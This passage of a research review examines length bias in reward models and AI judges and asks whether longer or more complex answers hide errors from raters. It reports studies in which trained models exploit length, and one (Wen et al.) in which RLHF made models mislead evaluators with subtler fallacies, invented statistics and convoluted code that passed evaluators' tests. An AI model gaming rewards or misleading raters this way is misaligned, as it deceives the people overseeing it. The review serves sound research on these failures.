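They calculated the last row by grouping answers into 20-token ranges of length and comparing the rise in scores within each group with the overall rise. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within the groups, so the trained model scored higher almost entirely because it wrote longer answers.

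The 2% is less certain than it looks, because the answers before and after training overlapped little in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model, which kept the answers shorter. This time 15% of the gain was not due to length, which is still a small share. The Stack Exchange model may have relied less on length because its answers were close to the maximum length from the start.

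WebGPT had the smallest skew towards long answers in its data but the greatest dependence on length after training. The skew alone therefore doesn't determine how much longer answers will become. That also depends on whether the reward model can learn anything besides length from the data.

Removing the skew had mixed results for the same reason. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack Exchange, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained model wrote shorter answers than it had before training (148 tokens against 203), and an AI judge preferred them 57% of the time to answers from a model trained without this balancing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then predicted raters'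 choices only 52.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except the number of tokens:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5, whatever they said. An AI judge then compared the results with answers from the model before training:

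| Win rate against the original model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Original model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judge may have been biased towards longer answers, though the last row of the table shows that such a bias can't fully explain the result. The answers in that row, each the longest of eight from the original model, were longer on average than those from length-only training on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and RLCD (117 against 98), but they won less often.

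They hypothesise that the penalty for straying from the original model made the difference. A model rewarded for length could repeat itself, but the penalty discourages this because repetitive text is unlike anything the original model would write. The model then has to fill the space with something more natural, such as further description. Length-only training without the penalty won only 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, which supports this explanation. A reward for length may therefore have produced some answers that were better, or at least looked better to the judge, but nobody checked whether they contained more errors.

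### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. This method adjusts the answering model directly on the preference data, raising the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. Its mathematics still contains an implied score for every answer:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. The training penalty is the same as for a reward model, but uses this implied score instead of a separate model's score. Any skew towards length in the data therefore directly affects the model being trained. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), by Park and colleagues,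 showed that DPO exploits length too, and linked this to the trained model writing answers unlike those in the preference data.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge a small amount, $\alpha$, for every token. The gap that training tries to widen then becomes:

$$\hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected}) + \alpha\,(\text{length of chosen} - \text{length of rejected})$$

The bonus for the longer answer attributes part of the rater's choice to length before the model learns from that choice. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. The gap then starts at 1 instead of 0, so the training penalty starts at 0.31 instead of 0.69, and the model changes less in response. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the penalty starts at 1.31 and the model learns more from the comparison, so training treats a short answer that beats a long one as stronger evidence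 of quality.

### A newer reward model and twice the length

The newer reward models have not put an end to the problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two versions of the language model Qwen3 with GRPO. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the four that marked down verbose maths answers in *One Bias After Another*. They tested the results on two sets of general requests, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the average length of the larger model's answers doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens:

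| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| After the modified method | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| After the modified method | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

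A reward model that penalises verbosity in maths can evidently reward it elsewhere. On general requests, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated with length at 0.134, the highest of the four newer models. This correlation is weak, but GRPO compares many groups of answers and rescales the scores each time, so a weak but persistent preference can add up. The correlation was measured on another language model's answers, so it can't show exactly how much of the doubling was due to the reward model's preference for length.

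The modified method multiplies each score by a number that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$\text{adjusted score} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \times \dfrac{\text{length}}{\text{average length in the group}}}$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.33 and scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. An answer of average length then keeps about 75% of its score, and an answer twice that long keeps about 60%. Suppose the longer answer scores 0.90 and the average-length one 0.75. The adjustment lowers these scores to 0.54 and 0.56, so the average-length answer wins. The longer answer would need an original score of at least 0.94 to win.

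They multiply the quality score by a length penalty because subtracting a fixed amount per token lets the model raise its score by writing very short answers, whether or not they are any good. When they tried subtraction, the quality scores fell at every strength of penalty. With multiplication, an answer that scores 0 for quality still scores 0 however short it is.

The larger model gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto with almost no increase in answer length, more than it had gained when its answers doubled in length. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell by 6.2 points under ordinary GRPO, although its answers became 2.7 times as long. Most of the extra text was therefore unnecessary for the improvement. An AI judge gave these scores too, so they measure what the judge liked and not how many errors the answers contained.

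### Longer answers with no rater to mislead

Training can lead a model to write longer answers because they score higher, but the added length is obfuscation only if it raises the score by making errors harder to find. In several of these experiments, length or formatting increased for reasons that don't involve hiding anything.

Li and colleagues also trained models on maths problems, where a program compares the final answer with the known solution, so padding can't get a wrong answer accepted. Yet on one set of problems, a model's average length rose from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens under ordinary GRPO, while its score stayed at 92.1. Li and colleagues attribute such growth to inefficient reasoning, in which models write much more working for a slightly better chance of being right. With the modified method, the model scored 94.0 using 1,764 tokens. On a harder set of problems, however, ordinary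 GRPO shortened the average from 13,213 tokens to 11,079.

The preference for bold type also has a simpler explanation than hidden errors. The two answers in each of Zhang and colleagues' pairs contained the same words, so any error was in both, and bold type adds no text for a reader to search. It may draw attention away from an error elsewhere, but GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold type across ordinary answers that nobody had chosen for their mistakes.

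DeBERTa preferred verbose maths answers, but the extra text can't have impaired its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it had no such ability on these problems.

Long answers could still obfuscate if raters can judge a short answer but struggle with a long one. Wu and Aji's evaluators may have overlooked some of the factual errors they rated leniently. To find out, researchers would need to lengthen both right and wrong answers and check whether raters become worse at telling them apart. The maths test in *One Bias After Another* lengthened only the right answers, so it can't show how often a reward model would accept a 477-word wrong answer. Because reward models don't work under time pressure, even a complete version of that test would reveal little about hurried readers.

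## Does extra length carry information, and are wrong answers longer?

The best argument for long answers is that readers often want the extra details, such as the deadline, the address and the possible grounds for appealing a parking fine.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, turn this argument into a formula. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

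$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. It usually grows with length, though pasting the same text three times triples the length and adds no information mass. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer adds beyond what the question already implies.

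The researchers tested the formula by having GPT-4 answer the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, first normally and then under various instructions. GPT-4 then compared each instructed answer with a normal one, so an instruction that made no difference would produce a win rate of 50%. Some instructions changed desirability but left information mass about the same. Answers that repeated the same text three times won less than half the time, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than normal ones.

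Other instructions changed how much information the answers contained. With AI judges, brief answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. When 25 people with expertise in language models compared the same answers, they chose the brief ones 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62%, so the preference for detail isn't limited to AI judges. Against normal answers of roughly the same length, people chose the brief answers 30% of the time and the detailed ones 56%, which roughly halved the gap.

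GPT-4 also wrote answers to set lengths, which it compared with normal answers averaging 364 words:

| Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 21% |
| 355 | 414 | 47% |
| 541 | 435 | 63% |
| 708 | 447 | 71% |
| 913 | 456 | 67% |

Each extra word adds less information as answers get longer, and the longest answers won less often than those of about 700 words. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. If the judge had chosen on length alone, the longest answers would have won most often.

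However, the formula describes only what the judge perceives. An invented court case adds as much information mass as a real one, and it lowers desirability only if the judge notices that it's invented. A long answer with a well-hidden error would therefore do well on both information mass and desirability. The faults in these experiments were mostly obvious, such as contradictions and insults, so the results don't show how judges treat subtle ones.

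### Questions that call for a long answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the value of length depends on the question. People usually like detail in answers to what the paper calls length-sensitive questions, such as requests to explain something as if to a five-year-old, but want a direct answer to length-neutral ones, such as what makes garlic spicy.

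Its reward model gives each answer a quality score and a length score, and estimates from the question how much length should count:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality score} + w(\text{question}) \times \text{length score}$$

On the WebGPT comparisons, an ordinary reward model matched the raters' choices 62.2% of the time. Two methods that suppress the effect of length on every question lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. The adaptive model reached 63.2%, although its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. When built on two other language models, the adaptive model still beat both suppression methods but matched the raters slightly less often than an ordinary reward model.

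These results suggest that length helps predict what raters want, but the paper's two classes are weaker evidence than they seem. Bu and colleagues labelled a comparison length-sensitive if the rater chose the longer answer and length-neutral if the rater chose the shorter one, so the label describes the rater's choice rather than the question. A model that always picked the longer answer would be right on every length-sensitive comparison and wrong on every length-neutral one, even if all the questions were the same kind. Their analysis of Reddit answers is better evidence. It found that the correlation between length and ratings differed between topics such as baking, academia and legal advice.

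Accuracy here also means agreement with raters, so a more accurate reward model may have learned their mistakes too.

### Do models write more when they are unsure?

Under the obfuscation hypothesis, answers should also get longer or more complicated when the model is wrong or unsure.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, measured verbosity in 14 language models. They chose questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. Averaged over five sets of questions, 29% of GPT-4o's responses were verbose. The researchers call this behavior verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they aren't sure.

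Some of the verbose responses were vague. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model replied, "It is very large." Other responses listed several possibilities. One model, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes. Models also repeated the question or added unrequested details and formatting.

Zhang and colleagues scored each response by the share of the correct answer's tokens that it contained, which favours longer responses. Concise responses still scored 12 percentage points higher than longer ones on average, and 20 points higher on questions about research papers. Longer responses scored higher in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and question set.

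Uncertainty rose with response length in the four models where they measured it. They suggest that when a model's uncertainty is high, no informative first word stands out, so the model starts with something safe, such as part of the question, and then takes more words to finish the sentence. This explanation doesn't involve raters. Earlier training on raters' choices may have strengthened this tendency, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

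The responses were also much shorter than the ones raters usually read. A reader can check a list of three animals at a glance, so errors in it are easy to spot. "It is very large" is harder to prove wrong than a definite number because it's vague, not because it's long.

### A training rule that is lenient on long mistakes

Wrong answers can also become longer because of how the training algorithm does its arithmetic. GRPO gives each answer an advantage $A$, which is positive if the answer scores above its group's average and negative if it scores below. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the standard version then divides by the answer's length:

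$$\text{weight on each token} = \frac{A}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, which is divided by each answer's length. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. Over many rounds, this can teach a model to write shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

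The researchers trained a small model on maths problems, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the scores, wrong answers on five test sets were substantially shorter than under standard GRPO. They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm.

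It is less clear how much the rule matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the rule has a fairly small effect in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and that it matters more in a related algorithm called GSPO. In a test on 100 school maths problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that a model's wrong answers were already longer than its right ones before GRPO training, at 281 tokens against 212. A short period of GRPO lengthened the wrong answers to 295 tokens and left the right ones at 212, so most of the gap had some other cause.

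A program checked the final answers in both Liu and colleagues' experiment and Li and colleagues' maths training, so wrong answers can grow longer without any pressure to obfuscate.

### Reasoning that the rater doesn't read

The lengths in these maths experiments include the model's working. Many current models write their reasoning separately from the final answer, and raters may see only the answer. If so, the length of the reasoning can't tire them.

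Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make the final answer longer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared models' final answers with reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on lengthened the typical answer by 16 words in the smallest model and made almost no difference in the larger ones, though a few answers became much longer. Kadam (2026), who reviewed 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests*, knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

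Total output is also not always longer when the model is wrong. On the difficult Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models used about as many tokens for wrong answers as for right ones. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. Totals that large presumably consist mostly of reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how long the answers a rater would read are.

### Radiology and law

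A study of radiology questions found almost no connection between length and correctness. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice questions, with and without a report of relevant medical evidence. Without the report, the median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for wrong ones. With the report, the medians were 660 and 668.

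The first difference is statistically significant but negligible. By the study's measure of effect size, a random right response would be longer than a random wrong one about 52% of the time, ignoring ties, so length is of little use for spotting wrong responses.

In legal research, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 open-ended questions about American law. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion set by practising lawyers and passed a check of its citations. Across the models, average answer length and accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.7.

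| | Average length | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,320 words | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 990 words | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 350 words | 12.6% |
| Lawyers' reference answers | 536 words | – |

GPT-5.5 came second of the 13 with some of the shortest answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with the longest. Drozdov and colleagues therefore think that length reflects the models' general ability and doesn't itself make answers better. They found that the extra words in a small set of published examples were mostly headings, background and explanations of undisputed points, whereas the lawyers stated the rule and the authorities directly.

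The grading may also favour long answers. It checks whether an answer contains everything it should, so each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion, while a false remark on another point may not lower the score. High accuracy on this test therefore doesn't mean that a long answer is free of errors.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The radiology and legal results are compatible because they compare different things. The legal correlation compares one model's average with another's, while the radiology medians pool the responses of all 34 models to all the questions. A rater usually compares two answers to the same question, often from the same model.

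An invented example shows how far these comparisons can diverge. Two models each answer an easy question ten times and a hard question ten times:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, wordy model, easy question | 9, of 400 words each | 1, of 450 words |
| Strong, wordy model, hard question | 6, of 700 words each | 4, of 750 words each |
| Weak, terse model, easy question | 6, of 100 words each | 4, of 150 words each |
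| Weak, terse model, hard question | 2, of 300 words each | 8, of 350 words each |

When the same model answers the same question, its wrong answers are always 50 words longer than its right ones. Comparisons that don't hold both the model and the question fixed give conflicting results. Across models, length looks like a good sign, because the wordy model averages 563 words and is right 75% of the time, while the terse one averages 230 words and is right 40% of the time. Across questions, it looks like a bad sign, because answers to the hard question are twice as long and right much less often. When all the answers are pooled, length looks irrelevant, with right answers averaging 391 words and wrong ones 403.

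In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the correlation between length and correctness was 0.78 across models but only 0.21 across 11,055 individual answers. Part of the weaker correlation came from the mix of questions, because all 15 models wrote longer and more correct answers to open questions than to partly structured ones. In *Legal Research Bench*, models fully answered 42% of the questions with six criteria or fewer and only 15% of those with thirteen or more. If questions with more criteria need longer answers, longer answers would fail more often across those questions, even though models that write longer answers succeed more often.

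Comparing answers to the same question matters most for obfuscation, as it does for length bias, but none of the correlations above isolates that comparison. The maths results come closer because they cover one model at a time, but they still average over questions of different difficulty.

### Difficulty, hedging and hiding

Hard questions can make answers both longer and more often wrong. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed more often on maths problems with longer reference solutions, with a correlation of 0.32. The models never saw those solutions, so their length could matter only as a sign of how much work a problem needed. A model that writes more on such problems may be responding sensibly to their difficulty, even if it gets more of them wrong.

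Researchers can remove much of this effect by having one model answer the same question many times and comparing its right answers with its wrong ones. An expert's answer would also help, by giving an estimate of how much length the question needs. Bushee and colleagues similarly used analysts' language as a benchmark for managers' language. The lawyers' answers averaged 536 words, and GPT-5.5 wrote about 450 words more than they did. That excess doesn't measure obfuscation, because it includes headings, background and anything else the lawyers left out.

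If wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same question, the model might still be hedging rather than hiding its mistake. A model that is unsure about a tax rule may give both possible readings and explain what each depends on, which makes the answer longer but also warns the reader. A model hiding a mistake would state one reading confidently and surround it with material that makes the mistake harder to find. A word count can't distinguish the two. They also affect approval differently, since an honest hedge can lower an answer's score, as it did when reward models marked down right answers that opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

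Finding no difference in length between right and wrong answers wouldn't rule out obfuscation either. Good and bad senders choose the same complexity in Perez-Richet and Prady's model, and averages can miss the U-shaped pattern that Aghamolla and Smith predict. The radiology result could therefore mean that length has nothing to do with hiding errors, or that right and wrong answers have become equally hard to check.

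## Do longer or denser answers make people miss errors?

A more direct way to test whether length hides errors than comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers is to give people both kinds in shorter and longer versions and measure discrimination, or how well they tell right from wrong. Discrimination should fall if the extra text hides errors, rise if it informs people, and stay about the same if it merely pleases them. Comparing lengths alone can't settle the question because it doesn't measure what readers notice.

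### How extra text could hide an error

The simplest way length can make people miss errors is dilution, in which a rater with limited time checks a smaller share of a longer answer. Suppose a rater has two minutes per answer and can check 240 words a minute. She can check all of a 400-word answer but only 40% of a 1,200-word one. Suppose also that each wrong answer contains one error at a random place, that she catches any error in the part she checks, and that she approves any answer in which she finds none. She then approves every right answer at both lengths, none of the short wrong answers and 60% of the long wrong ones. Her discrimination, the gap between her approval rates for right and wrong answers, falls from 100 percentage points to 40.

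Dilution helps wrong answers only if the rater tends to approve answers when unsure. If she rejected every answer she couldn't finish checking, she would never approve a long wrong answer, but she would also reject the long right ones. The extra 800 words must also look relevant, because she can skip irrelevant text such as a greeting or an offer of more help. And they mustn't add errors. If the long answer had three errors at random places, she would have a 78% chance of finding at least one in the part she checked.

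Discrimination can fall because raters have become more lenient, even if errors are no harder to see. Suppose raters accept 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 34 points. If longer answers make them more lenient without changing what they notice, acceptance could rise to 98% for right answers and 84% for wrong ones, under the bell-curve assumption that Perez-Richet and Prady use. The difference would shrink to 14 points, mainly because acceptance of right answers has little room to rise.

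Researchers can avoid this problem by asking raters how confident they are that an answer is right, instead of asking for a yes or no. They can then calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In the example, the AUC is 0.76 both before and after the raters become lenient, which correctly shows that their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

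### Short, medium and long explanations

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 24 people, most of whom regularly did analytical work or made decisions in their jobs. Each participant judged 15 AI answers to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. A typical question gives a statement about free speech and asks whether it depends on a particular assumption.

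GPT-5 wrote the 15 answers, each with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight were right. In the other seven, the researchers kept the analysis unchanged but put an error in the conclusion. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds. They had predicted that people would do best with the medium ones.

The first three rows of the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. The last row subtracts the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones:

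| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 75% | 46% | 69% |
| Right answers accepted | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| Discrimination (points) | −4 | 35 | 10 |

With short answers, people accepted wrong conclusions slightly more often than right ones. They discriminated between the two much better with medium answers, which fits the idea that some explanation helps readers check a conclusion. Discrimination fell by 25 points from medium to long answers. People accepted about 80% of right answers at both lengths but many more wrong ones when answers were long, which fits obfuscation rather than greater leniency.

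The evidence for this is weak, however. The 95% interval for the share of wrong answers caught is 36% to 71% at medium length and 17% to 49% at long length. If we treat the estimates as independent, discrimination fell by roughly 25 points, plus or minus 32, so it may not have fallen.

Friedman and colleagues also didn't write a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question, so the questions with medium answers may have had more obvious errors. There were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so at least one length had no more than two. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but it can't fully separate the effect of a length from the effect of the few questions answered at that length.

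The experiment also can't test dilution, because every error was in the conclusion. Even the longest answer takes less than a minute to read, and a reader who skipped the middle would still see the wrong conclusion. To catch the error, people had to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the analysis. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". All the answers were also much shorter than the page about the jacket, and most chatbot users would call even the long ones brief.

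### More words, more confidence

A larger experiment, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), varied the length of the explanation while keeping the question and answer the same. Each of 179 people judged 40 answers from one of three AI models, estimating the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

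The models gave their answers at three lengths. The shortest version had a median of 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often at every length, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results.

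People's confidence in the answers rose with each increase in length. For the step from short to long, the evidence was strong, with the data 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But the additional text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.57 for the shortest version and 0.54 for the longest, and the data were about four times as likely if the two didn't really differ.

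In this experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike, which fits Lambert's suggestion that length can feel trustworthy, but the experiment doesn't show obfuscation. It also counts against the idea that explanations inform readers, since people judged answers no better after reading about a hundred words of reasoning than after a nine-word statement.

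However, participants could barely tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.57, which is close to guessing. Most of them didn't know the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time. If people can't find an error in the shortest version, their results can't show whether a longer one would have hidden it. Raters who know the subject can find more errors, so length could reduce their accuracy more.

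Stating uncertainty accurately did help. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as low-probability answers that began "I am not sure". People distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in these cases than with ordinary explanations. A short, accurate hedge can therefore help readers judge whether to trust an answer more than a paragraph of argument does, although reward models tend to score hedged answers lower.

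### After training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people judged the outputs of small language models before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning. They tested people who could often find errors.

In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. The researchers trained one version of this model with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In another task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the code and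 write their own tests.

Training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but people approved wrong ones much more often afterward. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with the task-specific reward model and from 47% to 70% with the Chatbot Arena one. Approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%.

These figures alone don't show that discrimination fell, because people may also have approved more of the right outputs. But Wen and colleagues also report how often people approved an output and how often they misjudged one, and the two figures together give the answer. Each additional approval of a wrong output adds one approval and one misjudgement. Each additional approval of a right output adds one approval but removes one misjudgement. If the share of right outputs stays the same, then:

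$$\text{rise in wrong outputs approved} = \frac{\text{rise in approvals} + \text{rise in misjudgements}}{2}$$

Subtracting the rise in misjudgements instead of adding it gives the rise in right outputs approved. The table applies this to the three cases, with every figure in percentage points of all outputs:

| | All approvals | Misjudgements | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
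| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the additional approval went to wrong outputs, so training made raters worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The calculation is approximate because the share of right outputs changed slightly, but a change of a percentage point or two wouldn't alter the conclusion.

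It is less clear that complexity was the cause, because convincing false claims make errors harder to find without making the text more complex. Wen and colleagues attribute the result for questions mainly to the content of the arguments. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators could easily spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its fallacies were subtler and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

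Complexity may better explain why people missed errors in the programming task. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths a program can take). In one example, the original model put its mistake in a short function called "check", where evaluators could easily find it. The trained model attempted the same problem with nested loops and conditions. Its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original program.

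The evaluators missed more errors in the trained model's programs even though they tried at least as hard. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of these programs, compared with 540 on each of the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. The small increase in time fits the code being harder to read, but the 600-second limit left little room for a larger one.

Wen and colleagues suggest that evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the trained model's programs were good at passing. If so, complexity hid errors by making it harder to find them by reading the code. But evaluators might have accepted incorrect programs just as often if the code had been easy to read. The experiment can't separate these explanations because training changed readability and test results together.

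The unreadable code in this experiment was a by-product of training that selected programs for passing simple tests, not a strategy. The researchers had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they imitated human approval with an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests in the set. A tangled program earned the same reward as a tidy one if both passed. If the reward had come from people reading the code, tangled code might have earned approval directly, but this experiment didn't test that.

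### Many claims in a conversation

Readers could also miss an error because an answer makes more claims than they can check. The largest experiments on this concern political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and used an AI model to rate their accuracy, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

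The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion methods, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Methods that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

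Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, 25 claims would include nine or ten inaccurate ones, and 10 claims would include about two.

The models apparently became more persuasive by making more claims, and people didn't penalise them for the errors that came with those claims. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

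*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. In one condition, the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words sent after about 92 seconds. This made it 4.2 points less persuasive and removed its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

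The researchers call the number of claims per conversation "claim density", but a conversation can contain more claims just by being longer. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one, or roughly 1.9 and 3.4 claims per 100 words. The restricted AI was therefore denser in the usual sense, yet less persuasive. These results are about the total number of claims, not the number per word.

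The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that padding alone would have been less persuasive. People rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less from it, but they rated it as more human.

People were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

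Even so, neither experiment shows that more claims made people worse at finding errors. The correlation of 0.05 covers a range of conversations, so it doesn't show whether people noticed more of the false claims in short messages. They may have been equally bad at noticing them at any length. The restriction also changed speed and length together, and the outcome was a political opinion rather than a factual answer that could be right or wrong.

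There is also some evidence that the AI didn't simply overwhelm people. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so an advantage gained by overwhelming them should have faded quickly. But when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

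### Length and references as signs of quality

Grading an answer differs from political persuasion because the rater's job is to look for faults. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to treat density and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant.

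For example, the researchers asked about passengers' rights when a bus is delayed. Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but Gemini's answer wasn't proportionally better. The evaluators did not consistently criticise Gemini's long list of references. In another case, one evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief".

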